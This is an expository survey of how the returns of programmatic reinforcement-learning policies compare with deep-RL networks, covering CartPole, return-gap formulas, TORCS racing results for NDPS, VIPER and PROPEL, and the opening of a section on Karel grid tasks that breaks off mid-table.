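# How the returns of programmatic policies compare with those of deep reinforcement learning policies

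## What is being compared, and how the gap is calculated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game character, learns from rewards how to act. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what it observes to the action it takes. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. In programmatic reinforcement learning, a smaller line of work, the policy is code that a person can read, edit and sometimes verify with ordinary software tools. Researchers test whether readable code performs worse by scoring a program and a network on the same task and subtracting one score from the other.

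### A pole on a cart

CartPole, a standard toy task, consists of a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to the top of the cart. At every time step, the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), pushes the cart left or right, and earns a reward of 1. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends when the pole tips too far, the cart strays too far from the centre, or the attempt reaches the step limit, which is 200 in the older version and 500 in the newer one. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so in CartPole it equals the number of steps.

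Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, give a program for the 500-step version that fits on one line. With x and v for the cart's position and velocity, and a and w for the pole's angle and angular velocity, it reads:

`if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6a − 2.3w > 0 then Left else Right`

Suppose the cart stands still at the centre and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right. The sum is −0.49, which is below zero, so the program pushes right and brings the cart back under the pole. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the same task with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm). The network takes the same four numbers, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and produces a probability for each push. A reader could not say what any single weight means. The program and the network both score 500, but this is only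 weak evidence that they are equally skilled, because 500 is the maximum.

In symbols, the expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over random starting positions and any other chance events. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms train on a discounted sum, while the tables in papers usually give the plain one (γ = 1). The difference is large: with γ at 0.99, a perfect 500-step CartPole episode is worth about 99. From here on J means the plain sum. Researchers estimate it by running the policy and averaging, over 16 starting states in Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, and over 100 episodes in Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning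 by Distilling Policies into Programs*.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for both kinds of policy, in which the aim is to find the policy with the highest return in some class. That class can be a network architecture, whose members differ only in their weights, or a programming language, whose members are programs. Any measured difference in return therefore reflects both the classes and the methods used to search them.

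### What counts as a program

Many studies use a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose grammar determines which programs are possible. Carvalho and colleagues use one that controls Karel, a simulated robot on a grid. The language has five actions, such as `move` and `pickMarker`, and five perceptions, such as `frontIsClear`, plus conditionals and loops, but no variables or subroutines. A program can be as short as "if a marker is present, pick it up and move". Because the language has loops, the line a program has reached also acts as a kind of memory.

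Decision trees are simpler. An ordinary tree tests one feature at each branching point ("is the pole's angle above 0.02?"), while an oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features. The CartPole program above is an oblique tree with a single branching point.

A policy written as formulas can have almost no branches. Kohler and colleagues give one for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. The policy calculates a score for each action from the car's position p and velocity u, and takes the action with the highest score. The score for pushing left is 0.969p − 30.830u + 0.575. This score is high when the car is already rolling left (negative u), and pushing left then adds to its momentum.

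The least restricted programmatic policies are Python programs written by a language model, which are not confined to a small grammar. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show a controller for units in the strategy game StarCraft that makes a ranged unit retreat when the nearest visible enemy melee fighter comes within 2.8 map units. The threshold rises to 5.7 for a few steps after the ranged unit attacks.

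The distinction between programs and neural networks is partly a convention. Kohler and colleagues also write small neural networks out as Python code, one multiplication after another, and the result is formally a program. In the comparisons that follow, a policy counts as neural if its weights were trained with deep reinforcement learning and it runs as a network.

### Four ways to obtain a program

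The oldest approach in this literature is imitation. Researchers first train a network, called the neural oracle or teacher, and then fit a program to its behaviour, a step known as distillation. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, they record what the teacher observes and does as it plays, then use a standard algorithm to fit a tree or formula that predicts its actions. However, a slightly imperfect copy soon reaches situations that the teacher never visited. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this over several rounds. In each round it runs the copy, labels the situations the copy reached with the actions the teacher would have taken, adds them to the data and refits the program. A variant, Q-DAgger, gives more weight to situations where a wrong action does more harm. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, present a related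 algorithm, NDPS, which uses a teacher to guide a search through a DSL. Imitation is easier than learning from reward, but the copy can score well below its teacher. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Hu and colleagues' PPO teacher scored 283 and the decision tree distilled from it scored 164.

A second approach uses no teacher and searches directly for programs with high return. Carvalho and colleagues do this with hill climbing. Their algorithm generates a random program from the grammar, then makes 250 variants of it, each by replacing one piece with a newly generated one. It runs every variant, moves to the best if that one beats the current program, and repeats. When no variant is better, it restarts from a new random program, until it has evaluated a million programs in total. The method works with any language that can be executed. However, it uses experience inefficiently because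 it reduces each episode to one number, and it can get stuck at a program that no single change improves.

Gradient methods, which train networks efficiently, do not apply to programs as they stand, because an if-statement jumps abruptly from one branch to the other. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, get around this by relaxing the program. They replace "if B then C else E" with a blend,

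σ(B) · C + (1 − σ(B)) · E, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

In the CartPole example B was −0.49, so the relaxed program would give the Left branch a weight of 0.38 and the Right branch 0.62. Choices between grammar rules also get adjustable weights, so the algorithm can tune both structure and constants by gradient. At the end it has to extract one program from the mixture, which can reduce performance. On DoorKey, a small grid task with a locked door, Hu and colleagues measured 0.63 for a relaxed policy and 0.32 for the program extracted from it. Their own method adds a penalty that narrows the mixture during training, and its final program scored 0.95.

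Most recently, researchers have had language models write and revise the code. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a description of the observations and actions, writes a Python controller, and gets back a record of one episode with its score. In the game Pong, one of its early controllers steered the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to the ball's predicted height five ticks ahead and halved the tolerance, and the score rose from −8 to +18 in the next episode. Revisions often make the controller worse (72 per cent of the Atari episodes scored below the best controller found so far in the run), so the system keeps its best program. For robot locomotion, the model writes only the terms of a formula, and a random search fits the numbers.

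Zhang and colleagues go further and let a coding agent read the environment's source code. The finished policy receives the same observations as the neural network it is compared with, but the agent that wrote it has read the game's rules, an advantage the network's training algorithm lacks. *EliteTable* (2026) reports a system that improves control programs by editing their source, but notes that matched comparisons with neural training on its tasks are still missing, so it does not yield a gap.

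### The return gap

The return gap is

G = J(network) − J(program)

with both policies on the same task. It is positive when the network leads and negative when the program does. Since a point of return means different things in different tasks, a normalised version helps:

g = G / (J(network) − J(random policy))

A g of 0 means that the program and the network have equal returns, and a g of 1 means that the program does no better than random actions. Kohler and colleagues scale returns so that the random agent scores 0 and the neural expert scores 1, which makes g one minus the program's score. The formula only makes sense if the network has learned something. When the network barely beats random play, the denominator is close to zero and g becomes very large.

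Verma and colleagues' results on three classic control tasks illustrate the calculation. They report the minimum score for each task but not the score of a random policy, so the last column uses the minimum instead.

| Task | Network | Program | G | Minimum score | G, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (200 steps) | 197.53 | 183.15 | 14.38 | 8 | 0.08 |
| Acrobot | −63.17 | −84.16 | 20.99 | −200 | 0.15 |
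| MountainCar | −84.73 | −108.06 | 23.33 | −200 | 0.20 |

The network's score depends on who trained it. Hu and colleagues' PPO network scored −98.57 on MountainCar. The program in the table would trail that network by 9.5 points instead of 23.3.

### Lap times and win rates

Some scores do not fit the formula directly. In car racing a lower lap time is better, so the network's time must be subtracted from the program's for a positive gap to still mean that the network leads. A car that crashes has no lap time. Verma and colleagues report the distance it covered before the crash, which cannot be subtracted from a time. Rajabpour and colleagues average the times of the networks that finish and also report the share that completed each unfamiliar track. That share matters as much as the time, because an average over finishers alone makes a policy that usually crashes look better than it is.

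A win rate depends on the opponent. If the program and the network each play the same third party, their win rates can be subtracted like returns, although two policies that both beat a weak opponent 99 per cent of the time may differ greatly in strength. If they play each other and there are no draws, parity is a 50 per cent win rate. The gap is the network's win rate minus the program's, so a program that wins 60 per cent of the games has a gap of 40 − 60 = −20 percentage points. Unlike returns, head-to-head win rates may not rank policies consistently, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

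### Splitting the gap in two

A positive gap invites the conclusion that programs are too simple for the task. That may be wrong, since the language may contain an excellent program that the search missed. Adding and subtracting the return of the best program in the language separates the two possibilities:

G = [J(network) − J(best program in the language)] + [J(best program in the language) − J(program found)]

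The first bracket compares the trained network's return with that of the best program the language can express, and it can be positive or negative. The second bracket measures search failure, which is the return lost by not finding that best program. Apart from sampling noise, it cannot be negative, because no program the search finds can have a higher return than the best one available.

This example uses invented numbers for 500-step CartPole and a language that allows only one test of one sensor. The network scores 490, the best program in the language 470, the program found 400 and a random policy 20. Then G = 90, of which 20 comes from the language and 70 from search failure, and g = 90/(490 − 20), or about 0.19. If poor training leaves the network at only 380, G becomes −20, with −90 from the language and +70 from search failure. The program found now outscores the network, although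 it still falls 70 short of the best program in the language.

For real tasks the best program is usually unknown, but CartPole is an exception. Verma and colleagues ran their method with two different tools for fitting the constants in a program. One gave the 183.15 in the table and the other 143.21, against 197.53 for the network. Their policy language can express weighted-sum tests like the one in Hu and colleagues' program, which keeps the pole up for 500 steps and would therefore score the full 200 here. So the language accounts for 197.53 − 200 = −2.47 in both cases, and search failure for 16.85 with one tool and 56.79 with the other. The whole of the network's lead came from the search. (This assumes that the search was free to use such tests in CartPole, as it was in car racing.)

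General-purpose Python is a limiting case because any network can be written as a Python program. The best Python program therefore performs at least as well as any network, and a positive gap can only mean that the search failed to find a good enough program. However, a person may not be able to read the best program.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, draw a similar distinction for out-of-distribution tests, which use tasks unlike those in training. They argue that a policy class does well on these tests if it contains a policy that generalises and the search can find that policy. The paper's lay summary calls these properties expressivity and discoverability, and applies them equally to networks and programs.

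### Choices that differ between studies

Two studies can use the same formula on the same task and still get different gaps because researchers set up the comparison differently. They choose the number of seeds, or independent training runs, for each method. They also set the training budget, and there is no obvious way to equate ten million environment steps with twenty calls to a language model. The tuning budget, the effort that goes into settings, prompts and features before the reported runs, often differs between the program and the network. If the program imitates a teacher, researchers decide how good that teacher is and whether it also serves as the network in the comparison. They may give the program a short list of objects or sensors and the network raw pixels or every available sensor. The reward function may favour speed over caution, which changes how a policy that maximises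 it behaves. Researchers can also report the mean over all seeds, the median, the best seed or the best single episode.

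## Car racing in TORCS: programs against the networks that taught them

The Open Racing Car Simulator, or TORCS, is an open-source driving game with a detailed physics engine. Verma and colleagues made it the main test of NDPS, their method for fitting a program to a trained network. Each lap yields both a reward and a time, and the gap between the program and the network depends heavily on which measure is used.

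### The driving task

Every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, the simulator sends the driving policy the car's sensor readings and waits for a command (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013, *Simulated Car Racing Championship*). In practice mode one car drives alone, so the policy doesn't have to overtake other cars or plan fuel stops.

The full game has up to 89 sensors, of which Verma and colleagues used 29. Nineteen of these are probably the range finders, which measure the distance to the edge of the track in different directions, up to 200 metres. The other ten are probably the car's speed along three axes, the engine speed, the rotation speed of each wheel, the angle between the car and the track, and the car's position across the track, which is 0 on the centre line, +1 at the left edge and −1 at the right edge. The policy sets the accelerator and the steering, which runs from −1 (full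 right) to +1 (full left).

The aim of racing is a short lap time, but a lap time arrives only once per lap, which is too rarely for a network to learn from. Researchers therefore train on a stand-in that scores every step, as Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Rajabpour and colleagues write out the reward behind the NDPS experiments:

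r = V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

Here V is the car's speed, θ the angle between its heading and the track, and d its distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalise sideways motion and distance from the centre line. If d uses the scale of the position sensor, a car doing 100 km/h straight down the middle receives a reward of 100 per step. At the same speed halfway to the edge, it receives 50. A human racing driver swings wide before a bend and then cuts to the inside, and this reward penalises both.

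### Switched PID controllers

NDPS looks for programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller holds one measured quantity near a target. At each step it calculates the error e, which is the target minus the latest reading, and adds up three terms:

action = c₁ · e(now) + c₂ · (sum of the last five errors) + c₃ · (e(now) − e(one step ago))

The proportional (P) term reacts to the present error, the integral (I) term builds up when an error persists, and the derivative (D) term reacts to the direction the error is moving.

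On CG-Speedway-1, the easier of two training tracks, NDPS found a steering program that is a single PID controller. Its target is position 0, the centre line, and its proportional, integral and derivative constants are 0.86, 0.09 and 46.51. Suppose the car is drifting left, with position readings of 0.096, 0.097, 0.098, 0.099 and 0.100. The three terms are then −0.086, −0.044 and −0.047, and their sum of −0.177 turns the wheel about 18 per cent of the way to full right. If the car were at 0.100 but drifting back at the same rate, the derivative term would change sign and the command would shrink to −0.085, which helps prevent overshooting.

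The acceleration program for Aalborg, the harder track, has one branch:

`if −0.001 < position < 0.001 then PID(engine speed, target 0.44) else PID(engine speed, target 0.40)`

Engine speed here ranges from 0 to 1. On a track ten metres wide, the test is true only when the car is within five millimetres of the centre line. It probably works as a crude way to detect straights, where the steering has had time to centre the car.

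The steering and acceleration programs for Aalborg together read two of the 29 sensors. Neither reads a range finder, so the car cannot detect a bend ahead and slow down for it. One modest engine speed has to be safe nearly everywhere on the track, which would largely explain the slow laps reported below.

The language does allow a program to respond to the road ahead. Its grammar, which Verma and colleagues call a sketch, lets a branch test any weighted sum of sensor readings, join tests with "and" or "or", and contain further branches. A program could, for example, aim for a lower engine speed whenever the range finder pointing straight ahead gives a short distance. The slow laps may be due more to the search missing better programs than to limits of the language, though nobody knows the best program for either track.

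### How NDPS fits a program to a network

NDPS first trains a driving policy with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm suited to continuous actions such as a steering angle. DDPG jointly trains a critic network to estimate the return that will follow an action and an actor network to choose actions with higher estimates. The trained actor then drives one lap while NDPS records its sensor readings and actions.

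NDPS then enumerates program templates, which are programs with blanks in place of the constants, and gives priority to short ones. For each template it looks for the constants that bring the program's actions closest to the network's. The quantity to minimise is

D = Σ ‖program(h) − network(h)‖

where the sum runs over the recorded sensor histories h. Bayesian optimisation does the fitting. It tries some constants, builds a statistical model of how D varies with them, and uses the model to pick the next constants to try. This produces a pool of programs that drive roughly like the network. NDPS tests each of them on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward. Verma and colleagues found the final result quite sensitive to this starting point.

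NDPS then repeats a cycle. It drives a lap with the current program and, as in DAgger, labels the situations the program reached (heading for a wall, for example) with the network's actions and adds them to the data. Next, it creates variants of the program by replacing pieces with new ones generated from the grammar, refits the constants, and picks the variant with the smallest D. If that variant earns more reward over a lap than the current program, the cycle repeats with the variant. Otherwise, NDPS stops and returns the current program.

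Imitating the network makes the search for a program easier. A small change in one constant can turn a good lap into a crash, so the reward changes erratically during the search. The distance between the program's actions and the network's is a simpler objective because it compares individual actions, whereas the reward depends on everything that happens in a long race.

Verma and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time. Each run had twelve hours to produce a program that could complete the race. The lap time is the average over a three-lap race, and the reward is the average per time step.

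| Policy | CG-Speedway-1: lap time | CG-Speedway-1: reward | Aalborg: lap time | Aalborg: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG network | 54.27 s | 118.39 | 109.66 s | 71.23 |
| NDPS program | 61.56 s | 115.32 | 158.87 s | 54.91 |
| NDPS without branches | 61.60 s | 115.25 | 165.13 s | 52.81 |
| Search without the network | 127.09 s | 58.72 | timeout | – |
| No states from the program's own laps | timeout | – | timeout | – |
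| No PID sketch | timeout | – | timeout | – |

Without a network to imitate, the search found a program that took more than twice as long per lap on the easy track, and it found no usable program on the hard one. Removing the network doesn't change the set of possible programs, so these failures are almost entirely due to the search. On the easy track, the same language could express a program at least 65 seconds a lap faster than the one the search found.

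The sketch, a form of human help, was just as necessary. Verma and colleagues already knew that switching between PID controllers was a sensible way to drive, and they wrote that knowledge into the grammar. The network was given no such information about the form of a good policy.

Branches contributed little. They saved 0.04 seconds on CG-Speedway-1, far below the one second that Verma and colleagues attribute to chance differences in starting position, and about six seconds on Aalborg. All these figures come from a small sample, which Rajabpour and colleagues put at three models per track.

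### Reward and lap time give different gaps

On CG-Speedway-1, the program earned 2.6 per cent less reward per step than the network but took 13 per cent longer to complete a lap. On Aalborg, it earned 23 per cent less reward per step and took 45 per cent longer. Reward alone would make the program look nearly as good as the network on the first track.

The reward formula explains the difference. It can be written as

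r = V · (cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

The expression in brackets measures how neatly the car follows the centre line, regardless of its speed. Lap time depends on speed, and neatness does not directly affect it. The reward per step increases with both, so neat driving can make up for much of the reward a car loses by being slow.

One can calculate how much neater the program was. Over a complete lap, the speeds add up to the length of the track, which is the same for both cars. The total reward for a lap therefore depends almost entirely on neatness. Multiplying the published reward per step by the number of steps in a lap, at 50 steps per second, gives these totals:

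| Track | Measure | Network | Program | Program relative to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | Reward per step | 118.39 | 115.32 | 2.6% lower |
| CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time | 54.27 s | 61.56 s | 13.4% longer |
| CG-Speedway-1 | Reward per lap | about 321,000 | about 355,000 | 10.5% higher |
| Aalborg | Reward per step | 71.23 | 54.91 | 22.9% lower |
| Aalborg | Lap time | 109.66 s | 158.87 s | 44.9% longer |
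| Aalborg | Reward per lap | about 391,000 | about 436,000 | 11.7% higher |

The program has the higher return on both tracks if an episode is one lap, but the network does if an episode is a fixed number of steps, even though each drives the same way in both cases. Lap time is the sensible measure for a race, and the network's laps were clearly faster.

The steering data fit this account. Verma and colleagues measured the standard deviation of the steering commands over a race. Commands range from −1 to +1, so the standard deviation cannot exceed 1. On CG-Speedway-1 it was 0.60 for the network and 0.13 for the program. On Aalborg, the harder track, it was 0.90 for the network and 0.25 for the program, so the network was steering sharply from one side to the other for much of the lap.

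The program also handled missing sensor readings better than the network. Verma and colleagues randomly blocked the engine-speed and position readings, chosen because the program depends on them. With each reading blocked half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and 71 metres on Aalborg, while the program covered 1,976 and 1,477 metres. At 90 per cent blocking, the program covered only 200 and 287 metres, still at least ten times as far as the network. The program also finished unfamiliar tracks on which the network crashed (covered in a later section). This network was fast but erratic, and a better-trained one might have driven more smoothly.

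### Trees as students

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, also imitates a trained network, but its product is a decision tree. It builds on Q-DAgger, the variant of DAgger that concentrates on situations where a mistake is expensive. The weight of a situation s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the teacher can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is the return if it first takes action a and then continues as usual. The minimum is over all actions, so w(s) is the cost of the worst possible mistake. For a car on a wide, empty straight it would be small, and just before a hairpin it would be large. VIPER draws situations from its data in proportion to w and fits a tree to them with CART, a standard algorithm. After several rounds it keeps the best tree.

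Bastani and colleagues construct a small example in which maximising agreement with the teacher would select the worse of two policies. That policy differs from the teacher in a tiny share of situations but loses the whole reward as a result, while the other differs in a large share and loses almost nothing.

The trees matched the networks that taught them on three tasks: cart-pole, a toy version of Pong, and Atari Pong with object positions as input.

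Bastani and colleagues prove that after enough rounds of Q-DAgger, with high probability, the student's return falls short of the teacher's by at most Tε plus a lower-order term, where T is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the weighted error of the fit. A student that closely imitates a good driver should therefore drive well too, but the guarantee doesn't ensure good driving if the teacher crashes. The proof requires a convex loss function, which has no suboptimal minima where the fitting could get stuck. The loss for decision trees is not convex, so VIPER relies on a heuristic and the guarantee doesn't cover its trees.

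### PROPEL

In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce this dependence on a fixed teacher with PROPEL, a method that alternates between two steps.

The update step holds the current program π fixed and trains a network f to correct it. The car follows the combined policy

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

where λ sets the size of the correction. If the program commands a steering value of −0.18, for example, the network might add −0.05. DDPG can train f in the usual way, because f is an ordinary network even though π is not.

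The projection step turns the combined policy h back into a program. PROPEL fits a new program to h by imitation, using the same kind of synthesis as NDPS and VIPER. The new program then becomes the base for the next correction. NDPS and VIPER amount to a single projection from a fully trained network.

The 2019 paper also proves a bound for PROPEL. Averaged over T rounds, the expected cost of its programs exceeds that of the best program in the language by an amount of order

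σ√(1/T + ε) + β

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error of the projection and β the bias of the gradients. Unlike the guarantee for Q-DAgger, this one limits search failure directly. It assumes, however, that cost is a convex function of the policy, so that blending two policies never costs more than the corresponding average of their costs. Driving violates this: passing an obstacle on the left is safe, and so is passing it on the right, but the average of the two commands hits the obstacle.

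Verma and colleagues ran much larger experiments than those of 2018, with five tracks and 25 seeds, and the policies could now brake as well as steer and accelerate. The DDPG networks trained for 600 episodes on each track, with settings that others had already tuned. Each policy drove a three-lap race and was scored on its best lap time. The table gives the median score over all 25 seeds, counting a crash as an infinite lap time, and the share of seeds that crashed. Where more than half of the seeds crashed, the median is infinite.

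| Policy | G-Track (3,186 m) | E-Road (3,260 m) | Aalborg (2,588 m) | Ruudskogen (3,274 m) | Alpine-2 (3,774 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.92 s / 0.00 | 322.59 s / 0.00 | 244.19 s / 0.00 | 340.29 s / 0.00 | 402.89 s / 0.00 |
| DDPG network | 78.82 s / 0.24 | 89.71 s / 0.28 | 101.06 s / 0.40 | crash / 0.68 | crash / 0.92 |
| NDPS program | 108.25 s / 0.24 | 126.80 s / 0.28 | 163.25 s / 0.40 | crash / 0.68 | crash / 0.92 |
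| VIPER tree | 83.60 s / 0.24 | 87.53 s / 0.28 | 110.57 s / 0.40 | crash / 0.68 | crash / 0.92 |
| PROPEL, PID program | 93.67 s / 0.04 | 119.17 s / 0.04 | 147.28 s / 0.12 | 124.58 s / 0.16 | 256.59 s / 0.16 |
| PROPEL, tree | 78.33 s / 0.04 | 79.39 s / 0.04 | 109.83 s / 0.16 | 118.80 s / 0.24 | 236.01 s / 0.36 |

### Students inherit their teachers' crashes

NDPS and VIPER have the same crash ratios as DDPG on all five tracks, at 6, 7, 10, 17 and 23 out of 25 seeds. Both methods probably imitated the same DDPG network for each seed, so when that network could not complete a lap, neither could the NDPS program or the VIPER tree. The ratios do not show which seeds failed, but ten exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

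Imitation also does not appear to have turned any successful driver into one that crashed. The programs were usually slower than their teachers, though, by an amount that depended on the kind of program. NDPS programs were 37, 41 and 62 per cent slower on the three tracks where DDPG has a finite median. VIPER trees were 6 per cent slower on G-Track and 9 per cent slower on Aalborg, but 2 per cent faster on E-Road.

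These failures are due more to DDPG than to the programs. An engineer who wanted one good program for Ruudskogen could train 25 networks, discard the 17 that crash and imitate one of the other eight. In the table, however, every failure of the teacher counts as a failure of the program. This is a reasonable way to measure the reliability of the whole procedure, but it understates what programs can do.

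On Aalborg, NDPS trailed DDPG by 49 seconds in the 2018 experiments and by 62 seconds in the 2019 experiments. The number of models, the lap that counted and the available controls all changed between the two, so one cannot attribute the extra 13 seconds to any one of them.

### Where PROPEL overtakes the network

PROPEL's trees match or beat DDPG on four of the five tracks. They are half a second faster on G-Track, which is effectively a tie, and ten seconds faster on E-Road. On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, most of the trees finish, while most of the DDPG networks crash. DDPG is faster only on Aalborg, by about nine seconds.

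The PID programs are slower than DDPG on every track where it has a finite median lap time, by 19 per cent on G-Track, 33 per cent on E-Road and 46 per cent on Aalborg. However, they finish the two tracks on which DDPG usually crashes. PROPEL's trees were 15 to 40 seconds faster than its PID programs on the first three tracks but crashed more often on the three hardest. On Alpine-2, the trees crashed in 9 of 25 runs, against 4 of 25 for the PID programs.

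The median lap time depends on both speed and reliability. With 25 seeds, it is the time of the thirteenth-fastest policy. On Aalborg only 15 of the DDPG networks finished, so their median is the third-slowest time among the finishers. PROPEL's PID programs had 22 finishers, so their median is near the middle of the group. The lap times in the table therefore make DDPG look slower than its successful networks typically were. This strengthens the evidence for DDPG's lead on Aalborg, but it may also account for part of the trees' ten-second lead on E-Road, where seven networks crashed.

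NDPS, VIPER and DDPG lost the same number of seeds on every track, so this distortion affects them almost equally. Their differences in lap time are a cleaner measure of the performance lost through imitation.

DDPG outscored PROPEL on two simpler tasks where the networks do not fail. On a continuous version of MountainCar, DDPG averaged 97.16 over 25 seeds, PROPEL's trees 96.56 and its PID programs 95.63. On Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pendulum upright, the scores were −132.70, −139.09 and −187.71, in the same order. NDPS fell much further behind DDPG, scoring 66.98 on MountainCar and −435.71 on Pendulum. This suggests that PROPEL's clearest wins in TORCS come from avoiding DDPG's failures, and that programs do not inherently drive faster.

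### The hand-written start

Unlike DDPG, PROPEL started from a working controller, the simple PID program in the first row of the table, which Verma and colleagues wrote by hand. This controller is very slow, averaging about 37 km/h on G-Track, but it never crashed. DDPG started from random weights and had to learn how to stay on the road. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of PROPEL's training method and its safe starting point.

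An appendix to the 2019 paper separates the two to some extent. There PROPEL starts from a DDPG network, as NDPS and VIPER do.

| Policy and starting point | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID program, from hand-written controller | 93.67 s / 0.04 | 119.17 s / 0.04 | 147.28 s / 0.12 | 124.58 s / 0.16 | 256.59 s / 0.16 |
| PID program, from DDPG | 97.76 s / 0.12 | 108.06 s / 0.08 | 140.48 s / 0.48 | crash / 0.68 | crash / 0.92 |
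| Tree, from hand-written controller | 78.33 s / 0.04 | 79.39 s / 0.04 | 109.83 s / 0.16 | 118.80 s / 0.24 | 236.01 s / 0.36 |
| Tree, from DDPG | 78.47 s / 0.16 | 85.46 s / 0.04 | crash / 0.56 | crash / 0.68 | crash / 0.92 |

On the two hardest tracks, PROPEL loses its advantage over DDPG when it starts without the hand-written controller. Their crash ratios are the same, 0.68 and 0.92, so finishing these tracks depended on starting with that controller. On Aalborg, PROPEL crashes more often than the networks it started from.

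The results are more favourable on the easier tracks. When PROPEL starts from DDPG, its trees still tie with the network on G-Track and beat it by four seconds on E-Road, where their crash ratio is 0.04 against the network's 0.28. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the training method, although the extra training after DDPG finished may also have helped.

The PID programs that started from DDPG crashed more often on all five tracks than those that started from a hand-written program, but their median laps were 11 seconds faster on E-Road and 7 seconds faster on Aalborg. Programs that do not crash can evidently learn some of the speed of a fast but unreliable teacher.

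A fairer test would give the same controller to a network. Cheng and colleagues did this in TORCS with a method called CORE-RL, using a PID-like controller similar to those in the NDPS paper. Their car follows a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1/(1 + λ)) · u(network) + (λ/(1 + λ)) · u(controller)

With λ = 4, the network contributes 20 per cent of the command and the controller 80 per cent. In one version, λ varies during the drive, and the controller's share grows when the network's predictions of future reward prove poor. In five runs per setting on CG-Speedway, this version had significantly better lap times than the controller alone or DDPG alone, and it varied less between runs than DDPG.

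A network, like a program, can thus benefit from a hand-written controller. CORE-RL's policy is a hybrid, since the controller keeps running beside the network, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare it with a synthesised program. That comparison would have been easy to make, because PROPEL's update step uses the CORE-RL technique and produces such a hybrid in every round. However, the published tables give lap times only for the programs fitted to the hybrids. The hybrids would be the natural comparison for PROPEL's programs, because both had the same starting point.

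### Stronger neural racers

DDPG was the only neural method in these TORCS comparisons that could finish the tracks. In 2019, Verma and colleagues also tried PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, but neither learned to complete a lap. "The network" in the tables above therefore refers only to DDPG, an unreliable algorithm, with one set of settings.

No published study since then appears to have raced a synthesised program against a clearly stronger network in TORCS. Rajabpour and colleagues retrained the networks in 2025 but still used DDPG. With a reward that encouraged more cautious driving, discussed in a later section, 13 of their 30 networks learned to complete CG-Speedway-1 and 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. The successful networks averaged 77 seconds a lap on CG-Speedway-1 and 144 on Aalborg. The 2018 NDPS program was faster on CG-Speedway-1, at 62 seconds, and slower on Aalborg,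 at 159.

Neural racing policies have improved considerably on other platforms. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), a learned policy for radio-controlled cars beat an expert human driver who had placed fifth in the Polish indoor championships. *End2Race* (2025) reports a PPO policy that averaged more than 8.5 metres per second on every test track and outpaced planners that rely on a map and a precomputed racing line, so PPO's failure in the 2019 experiments is weak evidence about what it can do in racing.

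The baselines in this newer work include readable controllers, but engineers wrote them by hand rather than finding them by search. Learned policies beat these controllers in some comparisons and lose in others. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports lap times more than 12 per cent better than Stanley's, a classic steering controller, on a track modelled on a real one in Munich.

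*RLPP* (2025) describes a learned correction to pure pursuit, a simple rule that steers towards a point further along the path. On a real scaled-down car, the correction cut the average lap from 14.35 to 13.60 seconds. Two conventional controllers that use a model of the tyres were still about 7 per cent faster than the learned system. Neither the PID sketch nor the DDPG network in TORCS had such a model of the car's physics.

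## Karel grid tasks: searching for programs without a neural teacher

In TORCS, most of the programs imitated a trained network, so a bad network could produce a bad program. The Karel experiments have no such teacher, and the search uses only each program's return. The Karel language is small enough for people to write perfect programs by hand, which makes it possible to separate the limits of the language from the failures of the search.

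### Karel's sensors and language

Richard Pattis introduced Karel, the grid robot from the first section, in a 1981 textbook to teach programming. Its five actions are to move one square forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. If a wall blocks `move`, the robot turns around instead. Its sensors detect whether the squares in front, to the left and to the right are clear, and whether its own square holds a marker. These four yes-or-no values allow only 16 different readings, and most squares in an empty room produce the same one.

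The DSL adds `IF`, `IFELSE`, `WHILE`, `REPEAT` (up to 19 times) and `not`. Most of the studies below limit programs to about 45 symbols and restrict how deeply loops and conditions can nest.

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defined six tasks, each with a maximum return of 1. The grid sizes include the outer wall, so Harvester has 36 markers to collect.

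| Task | Grid | Aim | Return |
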